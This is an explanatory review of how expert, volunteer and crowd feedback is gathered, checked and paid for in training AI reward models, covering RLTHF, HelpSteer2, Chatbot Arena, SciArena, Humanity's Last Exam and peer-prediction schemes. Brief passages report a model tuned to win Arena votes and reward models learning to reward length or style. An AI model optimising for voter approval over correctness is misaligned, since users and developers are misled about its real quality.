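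### Sending doubtful labels to people

Choosing which examples to review works better when an AI has already labelled everything and people only have to correct its mistakes. If the AI is correct about 75% of the time, about three out of four random checks will only confirm its label.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) find likely mistakes in GPT-4o's labels by training a reward model on them, then ranking the training pairs by how far the model scores the labelled winner above the loser. Where the gap is small or negative, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data. They have people label pairs from this end of the ranking, then retrain the reward model on those labels and the AI labels that seem most reliable. They also reverse the most contradictory labels without human review.

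On a set of chatbot conversations, this raised accuracy on new pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling only 6% of the data. On a set of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with people labelling 7%. Each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a randomly placed one on the conversations, and five times as much on the summaries. The corrections had little effect unless Xu and colleagues also repeated the human labels several times in the training data and left out doubtful AI labels. Without these two steps, accuracy on the conversations was still below 76% after five rounds, rather than nearly 88%.

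*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses people to find a reward model's weaknesses and AI to supply most of the data that fixes them. Annotators verify a gold set of preference pairs, and the researchers find the ones the reward model gets wrong. For each one, they retrieve up to eight similar pairs from a large public collection. AI judges label these, using the closest human-verified pairs as examples. After eight rounds, reward models and AI judges filter tens of millions more pairs with no human involvement.

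People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but their work made a large difference. In a test on an earlier version of the data, eight rounds with human guidance brought the average benchmark score to 83.0, compared with 74.5 for AI filtering alone. The annotators' labels were more useful when they had more help. Their labels raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer required, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well.

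These labels each took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70, so they are far from specialist judgements. Liu and colleagues report that people without the relevant expertise could not easily judge some of the pairs, and that the only practical alternative to paying experts was to use AI models with tools. Annotators also discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Some of these were too vague to judge, but others may have been the pairs a developer would most want an expert to label.

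Methods that look for doubtful labels also tend to miss confident mistakes. Suppose an AI mislabels 2,000 of 10,000 diagnoses, assigning low confidence to 1,500 of those labels and high confidence to the other 500. Experts who review the 3,000 least certain labels might correct all 1,500. The remaining 7,000 labels would still contain 500 errors, about 7%, and these would probably be the most persuasive ones. A random check of 300 of these labels would find about 21 mistakes, which would reveal the problem but leave most of the errors in place.

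For this reason, *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelling budget between questions on which a model's repeated answers disagree and questions on which its answers agree but which look unlike those it has already got right. The method did better than random selection on school mathematics (43.6% against 34.6% after four rounds in one test). However, some of that lead comes from extra training data that the model labelled itself, and the questions had checkable answers. Dividing the budget still seems sensible for expert work, where a confident error can otherwise go unnoticed.

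### What $100 judgements would buy

Suppose one careful judgement takes a specialist 30 minutes and costs $100. ProMedical's physicians needed that much time, but the price is far more than the $2.16 ClinAlign paid for a quick comparison. The implied rate of $200 an hour is four times the median advertised for AI training work but half of what some lawyers can get.

| Expert judgements | Cost | Working time | Nearest result for the stories |
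|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10 million | 50,000 hours | The ceiling, training directly on the expert's scores |
| 10,000 | $1 million | 5,000 hours | Fine-tuned proxy, about 80% of the gain |
| 3,000 | $300,000 | 1,500 hours | Prompted proxy, about 35% of the gain |

The last column is probably optimistic because it assumes that human feedback would be as easy to learn from as Opus's. The differences in scale still matter. Fifty thousand hours is a year's work for about 25 full-time specialists, and a narrow field may not have 25 who are willing. Fifty people could provide five thousand hours by working two hours a week for a year.

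A developer with $1 million could divide the 10,000 judgements like this:

- 7,500 for training, with 3,000 in the first batch and 1,500 in each of three later rounds ($750,000).
- 1,500 for a test set of 1,000 outputs, half of them judged by two experts ($150,000).
- 1,000 for ten checks for over-optimisation ($100,000).

In this plan, only one expert judges each training output. If three experts judged each one, the 7,500 judgements would cover 2,500 outputs, fewer than the first batch alone needs. As a compromise, a second expert could judge a random tenth of the training outputs, and a third could judge those on which the first two disagree. The 750 second judgements would cost $75,000, and any third judgements would add to that.

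Having an AI label everything first could make a labeling budget go further. Experts would then review only the doubtful labels and a random sample of the confident ones. RLTHF suggests that the savings might be large, but nobody has shown this with labels that only a specialist can provide.

### What to ask experts for

The evidence supports a fairly specific order for expert data:

1. Outputs from the current model, because old answers may not contain its latest mistakes. Updating on fresh outputs accounted for part of the saving that Asghari and colleagues found.

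2. Near-miss errors, in which a good answer and a bad one look alike. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, uses pairs in which a changed word may introduce a factual error. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters picked the right answer 71.9% of the time when both had the same style. When the wrong answer had the better style, it picked the right one only 42.1% of the time, worse than guessing. For the best 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on their main curated dataset, the figures were 95.0% and 86.5%. Experts can plant such errors in sound work, but some should be mistakes that a model made by itself.

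3. Reasons as well as choices. The expert should identify the faulty step and explain what is wrong with it, because Ye and Benton's proxies learned as much from critiques alone as from critiques with scores. The explanation should be full enough for a reader outside the field to find the same fault in another answer.

4. Several raters for at least a sample, with every vote kept. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had three people judge 160 pairs from a widely used dataset and explain their choices. When the raters disagreed, the original label was a plain mistake in only 2% of cases. Far more often they had applied different criteria (29%) or set the bar at different heights (37%). A majority vote would hide this. The form should also let raters mark both answers as bad, since many pairs in the part of the dataset about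 harmlessness had no acceptable answer.

5. The rater's field, qualifications and experience, recorded with each judgement. With eye scans like those that general practitioners judged for Med-RewardBench, a developer could then give an ophthalmologist's vote more weight, or find out later that nobody qualified had looked at them. Raters should also be able to say that a question is outside their field.

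6. Held-out gold items that never enter training. Ye and Benton needed on the order of a thousand judgements to measure reliably how well a proxy's scores followed the expert's. Even a positive correlation did not guarantee that training would help, and their formula for predicting progress usually forecast a rise while the expert's scores were falling. Developers therefore need experts to judge what the trained model writes, including some outputs that the reward model scores highly.

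7. Fresh rounds as the model changes. Ye and Benton took the proxies from successive rounds and used each one to train a new copy of the story-writing model from scratch. All of the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well at the start. After several hundred steps, the later ones agreed more, and those from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain. The first, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not. A developer that spends its whole budget on one large batch before training starts would end up with a judge like that one.

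## Open contributions from volunteers and users

Developers usually don't share the expert judgements they buy. Many professionals already use chatbots at work and notice when an answer in their own field is wrong. If they recorded their corrections in a shared collection, every developer could train on them and outsiders could check them for mistakes.

In *The future of open human feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) propose something close to this. They object that leading AI companies collect most human feedback and keep it private. They look for better practices in peer production (the way volunteers write Wikipedia), open-source software, and citizen science, in which members of the public gather or classify data for researchers.

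The proposal centres on a feedback loop between users and specialised models. For example, a group of kidney specialists might use a model built for their field and correct its answers. The developers train the model on those corrections, and the specialists get a better tool, which gives them a reason to keep correcting it. The corrections also go into a general pool that anyone can use.

This could help with a common complaint about citizen science. Hall and colleagues, whose paper The Living Library summarises, argue that people take part because they care about the topic or the other people involved, but scientists often treat them mainly as a source of data. Specialists who label answers for a model they will never use are in a similar position.

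The loop works only if the people giving feedback can tell good answers from bad ones. Existing schemes differ most in how they try to ensure this.

### Volunteers who wrote and ranked answers

OpenAssistant was a project to build an open dataset for training chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Some wrote prompts, and others replied as the chatbot. Several people then ranked the replies to each prompt. The project merged their rankings with a voting method that compares replies in pairs, settles the pairs with the most lopsided votes first, and ignores any later result that contradicts those already settled.

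The project did not ask for credentials. It instructed volunteers to look up facts and to skip a reply if they couldn't tell whether it was valid, which works only if people know the limits of their own knowledge. Contributors earned points and places on leaderboards. Many of the points for a reply depended on other volunteers ranking it highly, so the system rewarded answers that volunteers would like as well as good answers.

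In a survey of 270 contributors, over 95% were glad they had taken part and 62% found the tasks enjoyable, though 41% found them repetitive. Many most enjoyed writing the chatbot's replies because the topics were so varied, even though this was among the hardest tasks. The survey went out on the project's chat server, so it probably missed people who had lost interest. A few very active users produced much of the data. The annotators were 89.1% male with a median age of 26, an age at which few people have spent long in a specialised profession.

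OpenAssistant released everything under a permissive licence, so other researchers could test how useful the data was. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) trained the same 70-billion-parameter model separately on four open datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The "hard chat" part of RewardBench uses pairs in which the worse answer is only subtly flawed, and guessing would score 50%.

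| Training data | Who rated it | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 91.3% | 59.2% | 89.9% |
| HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset | 143 people | 94.4% | 54.6% | 65.6% |
| HelpSteer | About 200 hired annotators | 93.3% | 59.7% | 54.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 hired annotators | 91.3% | 80.3% | 90.7% |

The three older datasets were nearly useless on hard chat. Wang and colleagues cite this as an example of poor data quality in their later paper on rating formats. But the volunteers' data did about as well on hard chat as the first HelpSteer and far better on maths and code, so relying on volunteers was apparently not the main problem.

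HelpSteer2 used answers from stronger models than HelpSteer did, and at least three people rated each answer instead of one. Reviewers checked every rating at least twice, and about half of the ratings were discarded. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.791. This process would be hard for an open project to copy, because volunteers might stop contributing if half their work were discarded.

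HelpSteer2's annotators weren't specialists either. The researchers tried to remove all prompts containing code because the annotators lacked the expertise to judge it. The 80.3% figure therefore shows that careful lay rating can catch subtle flaws in general answers, but it doesn't show that lay rating would work for proofs or diagnoses.

OpenAssistant's rankings compared answers that people had written, but its reward models had to score answers written by a language model. Recruiting experts would not have fixed this weakness by itself. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that it is partly why reinforcement learning improved their models less consistently than it had improved OpenAI's InstructGPT.

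### Votes that people cast for other reasons

Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to biology, vote answers up or down to help other readers. Those votes are also preference data, and nobody had to recruit the voters. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) turned the votes into 5.8 million training pairs.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) paired two answers to each forum question and treated the one with more net votes as better. It first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site scored 83.3%, even though much of the test isn't about mathematics. Voters on specialist sites may know more or may read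 more carefully, and the comparison can't separate the two.

The researchers then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, the models kept getting better at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers. On questions with a known right answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones. On tests based on the tastes of people or AI judges, the models did not improve steadily with more data. This suggests that the models learned more about correctness than about taste from the extra votes.

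Forum votes may also make a small set of expert labels more useful. Training on the votes first, and then on a smaller set of human preferences, raised scores by more than 5% on many tests. The benefit was larger when the set of human preferences was small, and the smallest set had 7,000 examples. This study didn't include specialists' labels, but a developer with a few thousand of them could easily try the same method.

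An earlier experiment was much less successful. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, trained a small model on Stack Exchange votes alone and found that it gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people liked. On another set of human comparisons, it picked the preferred answer 51.1% of the time. One reason was that people rarely post irrelevant answers, so the model had not learned to give them low scores. Adding answers to related questions as bad examples in training raised its score for ranking Stack Exchange answers from 31.2 to 64.3. (The score is 100 if the best answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.) Some of this gain was to be expected because the test included the same kind of bad example.

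Model size may explain the difference between the two studies. Rosset and colleagues' model had about 220 million parameters, compared with at least 1.5 billion in *WorldPM*, and a larger model may have learned enough in pretraining to separate the quality of an answer from its writer's style.

The votes have faults that a larger model can't remove. Rosset and colleagues note that an answer's position on the page affects its votes, and that popular answers tend to become more popular. A vote also doesn't show the voter's reasons or knowledge, so a professor's vote counts the same as a first-year student's.

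The supply of forum votes may also shrink as people take questions to chatbots instead, leaving forum users less to answer and vote on. The loss would matter most for recent topics, such as a new drug, that older votes don't cover. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' proposal has an advantage here because it would collect feedback where people now ask questions.

### What Chatbot Arena's checks measured

Chatbot Arena already collects feedback in this way, and its votes trained one of the reward models in the experiment on misled raters. Visitors enter a prompt, compare two models' answers, and learn the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in the site's first nine months in *Chatbot Arena*. Visitors got free access to more than 50 models, including the best commercial ones, and voting jumped whenever the site added a model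 or updated its leaderboard.

Users must agree to public release of their data before they start. LMArena, the organisation that now runs the site, announced the release of 140,000 conversations with votes in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by asking "experts" to judge some of the same answers, including those from contests between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. *VisionArena* (2024) made a similar check on questions about images, and its figures leave out ties.

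| Contests | Users agreeing with experts | Experts agreeing with one another | The experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo against Llama 2 | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% | Graduate students |
| GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5 | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% | Graduate students |
| Image questions | 72% | 77% | PhD students |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. However, the contests with Llama 2 were so one-sided that agreement with the experts is weak evidence of quality. The first expert preferred GPT-4-Turbo 89.4% of the time, so a rater who always chose GPT-4-Turbo without reading the responses would have matched that expert more often than the users did.

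The graduate students weren't specialists in the users' topics. They spent three to five minutes on each pair and looked facts up online, so the test compared quick voters with careful ones. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The physicians who relabelled medical questions, partly drawn from Arena data, also agreed with one another more often than with the original labels.

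### An expert's question without an expert's verdict

LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes an attempt to identify expert prompts in the Arena's data. An AI model checks each prompt for a specialist's reasoning or knowledge and tags about 5.5% of them as "expert". Another model sorts all the prompts into 23 occupational categories, such as law and government or medicine and healthcare. LMArena released 5,000 of the expert conversations. It acknowledges that a model's tags are noisier than hired experts' judgements would be.

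The tags describe the question but don't show whether the voter is an expert. One of LMArena's examples of an expert prompt is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it is used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. An economist might ask this to test a model, but a student who has just seen the theorem in a lecture might ask it too. The student would be unlikely to notice if the answer left out one of the theorem's conditions.

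LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* blurs this difference by describing the same data as prompts "from expert users" and attributing the results to experts' higher standards. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on the general leaderboard and Grok 4.1 scored 1465, but Opus led by 105 points on expert prompts. On the scale that such leaderboards normally use, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so a 105-point lead means winning about 65% of the time.

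Hard questions seem to separate models better. The scores of the top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert prompts, compared with an average of 56 on random samples with the same number of votes. But a wider spread doesn't show that the voters were right, since they could also produce one by preferring convincing wrong answers.

Scale AI classifies the voters instead. For a study of its own comparison site, Showdown, Scale Labs took people's latest job titles from their résumés and sorted them into 12 professions. The study, *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), concludes from more than 100,000 comparisons that people's professions affect which models they prefer, beyond the effect of the topics they ask about. Profession is a better basis for finding expert votes, but the voter's field also needs to match the question, since a tax lawyer asking about a rash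 is a lay rater.

In an arena, the person who asked the question is normally the only one who votes on the answers. This is a problem even when that person is an expert in the subject, because people usually ask about what they don't know. A cardiologist who asks about an unfamiliar drug interaction can judge whether the answer is plausible, but may have to look it up to find out whether it's right.

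### Researchers judging answers in their own fields

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an open collection of expert judgements. Researchers use its site to ask questions about the scientific literature. The site retrieves 30 relevant passages and abstracts, gives them to two models, and shows the researcher both answers with their citations. By January 2026, the site had compared 47 models and collected 20,832 votes.

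The project began with 102 researchers in natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. To check their votes, Zhao and colleagues took 400 questions and had a second researcher from a closely related field judge the same answers. The two agreed 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. When researchers judged their own earlier questions again after at least two weeks, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time.

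That is well above the roughly 70% agreement among physicians from many specialties who relabelled medical questions. Matching raters to questions may explain some of the difference. The training and the citations probably helped too, since a researcher unsure of a claim can check the paper behind it.

SciArena later opened to everyone, with software to filter out suspicious users but no check of credentials. Three of its creators reviewed 150 of the new votes. They set aside 17 because they didn't know the subjects well enough to judge, a problem the organisers of any open project could face. Of the other 133, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. With so few votes, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

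Zhao and colleagues released the votes and used 2,000 of them to test AI judges. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers 65.1% of the time, even though o3 also wrote the answers that researchers liked most. The researchers' own agreement rate was 82%, which suggests that these votes contain information that AI judges could not supply in 2025, though newer models may do better.

SciArena also gives researchers a practical reason to return. In one study, four researchers spent an hour with each of several tools. They found SciArena's citations more relevant than those from ChatGPT's search mode or Perplexity. It also answered faster than OpenAI's and Google's "deep research" tools, though the long reports from those tools were sometimes more useful for open-ended questions. All four wanted to keep using SciArena, but four people are too few to show that researchers in general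 would, and the site's creators ran the study. Other fields are starting to get similar sites, such as BiomedArena, which LMArena supports for biomedical research.

### Votes for style, and models tuned to win them

Longer answers tend to win votes whether or not they are better. Arenas measure this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + γz))

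Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A is, and γ is how strongly voters respond to it. Zhao and colleagues report a γ for length of 0.141 on SciArena, against 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena, which compares models that search the web. If two models are otherwise equal, one unit of extra length gives the longer answer a 53.5% chance of winning on SciArena, 56.2% on Chatbot Arena and 58.2% on Search Arena.

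Voters on SciArena and Search Arena differ more clearly in how they judge citations. Researchers voting on SciArena favoured answers whose citations supported their claims (γ = 0.155) and marked down those with irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.154). On Search Arena, supporting and irrelevant citations helped about equally (0.29 and 0.27). An AI model classified SciArena's citations, so its figures contain some error, but the researchers do seem to have considered whether the sources fitted the claims.

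Professional-looking work can sway people in other ways. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets users upload their own data and compare two complete analyses of it. The study collected 2,038 votes from 779 users and had three AI judges assess 500 of the same pairs. The users chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges mentioned validation, consistent numbers and statistical support more often. However, figures can make a report more useful, and the judges had their own superficial preference for analyses that used more software tools and produced more files. The study had no gold labels, so it can't show whether the users or the judges were right.

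LMArena adjusts its leaderboard for length and formatting, and has also introduced a correction for emotionally expressive answers. These corrections change the model rankings but not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes has to make similar corrections or the model will learn to reward style.

Developers also have strong reasons to tune models for the leaderboard. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment now depend partly on Arena scores. Willison reproduces an April 2025 statement in which LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it entered was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tightened its rules. Willison also quotes an interview in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the version Meta released had no such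 tuning and therefore ranked lower. On SciArena, Llama 4 Maverick came 37th of 38 models.

Building a model to win public votes is a form of over-optimisation in which the public takes the role of the reward model. It also affects anyone who later trains on the votes, because some of the answers being judged came from such models.

### Rare specialties, private cases and licences

Open sites collect the questions people happen to ask, so small fields get little coverage. If one in 1,000 of the 140,000 released Arena conversations were about kidney disease, there would be 140 of them. If 5.5% of those counted as expert, only about eight would be left. LMArena dropped some occupations, such as the military, because too few prompts fell into them.

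Confidentiality keeps many of the most valuable cases out of open datasets. A lawyer can't paste a client's contract into a site that publishes conversations, and a doctor can't paste a patient's notes. They could ask about an invented case, but it would probably lack the odd details that made the real one difficult. A hospital could collect its doctors' corrections privately and release only those that don't identify anyone, though somebody would have to pay to have them checked.

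Licences are a further obstacle, because volunteers can give away their votes but not the rights to the answers they compare. The HelpSteer2 paper explains that many AI companies' terms forbid using their models' output to develop competing models. Its researchers therefore took only the prompts from a site where people share ChatGPT conversations, and had their own model write new replies. The same restriction could also affect SciArena, where more than half the models are proprietary. OpenAssistant mostly avoided the problem by having people write the answers and banning volunteers who pasted in ChatGPT's, but its reward models then learned from human writing rather than the model output they need to judge. Openly licensed models are now good enough to write the answers instead, which would avoid both problems.

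None of these schemes completes Don-Yehiya and colleagues' loop. A SciArena vote changes a model's place on the leaderboard, but it doesn't directly improve the answers the researcher will get next week. A specialised model that learned from its users' corrections could improve their later answers, and it wouldn't need many users. Two hundred kidney specialists who each corrected two answers a week would produce about 20,800 corrections in a year, roughly as many as all of SciArena's votes and about twice as many as the pairs in HelpSteer2. But the model would have to be useful to them before it had any corrections to learn from, so its developers might have to pay for the first few thousand.

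## Rewarded open contributions: prizes, peer comparison and judgement contests

An open offer of payment could bring in those first few thousand corrections, but it would also attract people who know nothing about kidneys. The developer often can't tell their judgements from a specialist's, because if it could judge the answers itself, it wouldn't need to buy judgements. A data company can interview applicants and dismiss the weak ones, but an open scheme has to rely mostly on its payment rule. That rule should make careful, honest work pay better than guessing, asking a chatbot, or reporting what others seem likely to report.

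### Prizes for questions that stump AI

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of specialised questions (HLE) that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised with a $500,000 prize fund. The fund offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading AI models would get wrong. About 13,000 succeeded and went to human reviewers, and 2,500 made it into the final test. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, and the paper lists them as authors. The prizes came to $200 per final question, less than the $350 to $3,000 of expert time that each ProfBench task required.

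The price was low partly because checking was quick. Reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. When Phan and colleagues had experts recheck the answers, the experts disagreed with 15.4% overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Relying on a single reviewer raised the disagreement rate in those three fields to 25%.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, then audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its own AI agents and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions in response, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last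 Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The most thorough check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026), combined expert review with repeated attempts by several AI models. Two independent teams of experts proposed a repair for each faulty question. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 were sound as released, 1,143 needed revision, and 689 remained uncertain. Some faults were ambiguous wording or a missing assumption, and the uncertain group includes subjects where correct answers are hard to establish, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Where the question or the official answer was wrong, correcting it raised models' accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The models had apparently been right about many of these questions, although the correction process used models' answers as evidence, which may have biased it in their favour.

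The prize rule probably made the errors more common. A question qualified if the models' answers differed from the contributor's, which happens when the question is hard but also when the contributor is wrong. Suppose the contributor's answer was wrong in 5% of the 70,000 attempts, and all of these qualified. Then 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, or 27%, would have had wrong answers. Some attempts were presumably new versions of the same question, so the real numbers will differ, but a small error rate among submissions can become a large one among the questions that reach reviewers.

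Writing a question is also easier to reward than judging an answer. The writer picks a topic they know well and needs to be right only about that, while a rater has to judge whatever a model has written, including answers at the edge of their field. A question that wins a prize can then be used in thousands of tests. A preference label applies to only one pair of answers, and a contest for the best of 10,000 labels would require judging them all again.

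HLE's organisers also ran a bug bounty, which invited the public to report errors in the questions. A bounty could work for model outputs too, because an expert can confirm a reported error much faster than they can find one. It would supply few labels for correct answers, though, because a proof with no reported errors may be correct or may not have been read by anyone.

### Hidden items with known answers

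Another way to check contributors is to mix in a few gold items, which trusted experts have already judged. Contributors don't know which items these are, so they have to judge every item carefully.

Suppose a batch contains 100 pairs of answers, and judging it carefully takes $400 worth of a contributor's time. Careful contributors are right 90% of the time and guessers 50%. The developer pays a fixed sum if the contributor gets enough gold items right, and nothing otherwise. Careful work then beats guessing if:

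payment × (chance that a careful contributor passes − chance that a guesser passes) > $400

The table shows the results for different numbers of gold items. It includes a contributor who pastes every item into a chatbot that is right 80% of the time.

| Gold items | Pass mark | Careful contributor passes | Guesser passes | Chatbot user passes | Payment must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 19% | 74% | $547 |
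| 10 | 8 | 93% | 5% | 68% | $457 |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 0.6% | 63% | $421 |
| 20 | 18 | 68% | 0.02% | 21% | $591 |

If a batch that passes pays $500 and includes ten gold items, careful contributors make an average of $65 per batch after the cost of their time, and random guessers make $27 with almost no effort. Someone could earn a living by submitting hundreds of random batches under false names. Using 20 gold items and a pass mark of 16 cuts the average for a random batch to $3, but contributors then spend a fifth of their work on items whose answers the developer already has.

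Contributors who paste everything into the chatbot are a much bigger problem. With 20 gold items, a pass mark of 16 and the same $500 payment, they earn $315 for a few minutes' work, four times what a careful contributor makes after costs. The payment would have to rise to about $1,220 before careful work paid better. Raising the pass mark to 18 would reduce that figure to about $850, but a third of careful contributors would then be paid nothing.

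It is cheaper to choose gold items that the chatbot gets wrong. If the chatbot did no better than chance on them, pasting its answers would pay no better than guessing. It also helps to choose items that lay raters get wrong, because lay raters could pass a test of ordinary items and still approve every persuasive wrong diagnosis in the rest of the batch. Finding such items takes experts, and at $100 a judgement and three experts per item, 20 gold items cost $6,000. The developer can reuse them with many contributors until people start to recognise them and share the answers.

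### Paying raters who agree with each other

Peer prediction pays raters by comparing their reports, so it needs no gold items. It assumes that two people who have both read an answer carefully will tend to notice the same things.

The simplest version pays raters for agreeing, and it has a serious flaw because they can earn more by using a shortcut than by judging carefully. Suppose two raters judge the same pair of answers and each gets $20 if they agree. Careful judging costs each of them $4 worth of time and is right 90% of the time, so two careful raters agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. They could instead pick the longer answer, which costs nothing and, we assume, is right half the time. The table shows what a rater earns on average, after costs.

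| | Other rater judges carefully | Other rater picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | $12.40 | $6 |
| Pick the longer answer | $10 | $20 |

A rater earns the most by using the same method as the other rater, whether that is judging carefully or picking the longer answer. But two raters who both pick the longer answer earn far more than two careful ones. They don't need to plan this together, because anyone who has noticed that raters like long answers can guess what the other will do. The developer then pays the full price but learns only which answer is longer.

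Agreement payments also penalise unusual opinions. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who thinks a paper is weak but expects other reviewers to mark nearly every paper as acceptable. The reviewer earns more by calling the paper acceptable.

Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, was one of the first attempts to fix this. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the raters predicted:

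score = ln(actual share of raters giving the answer / predicted share)

Suppose 30% of raters say a headache needs urgent tests, but on average raters predicted that only 10% would. Everyone who gave that answer scores ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10. The other 70% said it could wait, against a predicted 90%, so they score ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion for good reasons tend to think it more common than other people do, so a well-founded minority view should turn out to be more common than the average prediction. Picking the longer answer no longer earns a good score either, because if everybody does it and everybody expects it, the score is ln(1/1) = 0.

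Prelec proved that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes many raters who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. A panel of three physicians is too small, and asking for forecasts as well as verdicts adds to their work.

Chen and colleagues return to paying for plain agreement, but apply it to rankings. Each rater ranks several answers, and the payment depends on how many pairs two raters order the same way. If one ranks three answers A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, they disagree on only one of the three pairs, B and C, so they earn two-thirds of the maximum. The paper proves that if other raters are honest, an honest ranking gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given payment as a dishonest one. This is stronger than showing that honesty maximises average earnings,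 because it holds even for raters who dislike risk. In tests on simulated rankings and real sushi preferences, the payments also tracked the quality of the reports more closely than payments under the other methods tested.

The proof requires that nothing distinguishes the items in advance and that every rater is more likely to see two items in the right order than in the wrong one. Honest ranking pays better than any other arrangement only if raters also can't coordinate on an outside label for the items, such as their position in a list. Everyone can see the length of a chatbot answer, so it seems raters could coordinate on length instead of ranking honestly.

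*Carrot and Stick* (2024) uses three raters instead of two. When one rater prefers answer A to answer B, the method checks that choice against two other raters, one who compared A with a third answer, C, and one who compared B with C. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A, so the first rater earns a bonus when C beats B and pays a penalty when C beats A. This also assumes that raters have no shared shortcut. If everyone picks the longer answer, a bonus offsets every penalty, because any C longer than A is also longer than B, whereas careful raters, who make occasional mistakes, sometimes lose money.

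*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, presented by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan at a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, sets three goals for a scheme that collects preference data. The scheme should prevent raters from settling into an arrangement where nobody reads the answers, make honest reporting an equilibrium, and reward effort. They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which still compares raters with their peers, and "hope to prove" that it has all three properties. If they succeed, it would deal directly with raters who pick the longer answer.

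### One expert among lay raters

All these schemes struggle when the person who knows the answer is outnumbered. Suppose a physician who is right 95% of the time judges a persuasive wrong diagnosis that only 40% of lay raters reject. She earns $20 if she agrees with a randomly chosen lay rater. If she reports her honest view, they agree in 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 41% of cases, and she earns $8.20 on average. If she expects most lay raters to accept the diagnosis and endorses it herself, she averages $12. On ordinary questions, where lay raters are right 65% of the time, she averages $12.70 by answering honestly. The payment rule therefore encourages her to lie when most lay raters are wrong, which is when the developer needs her judgement.

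Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that raters are at least as likely to be right as wrong about a pair. Bayesian truth serum can help if there are enough experts. If a panel of 20 expects 10% of its members to choose the right diagnosis and five physicians choose it, they make up 25% of the panel and score ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.92 each. A single physician choosing it would make up only 5% and score −0.69.

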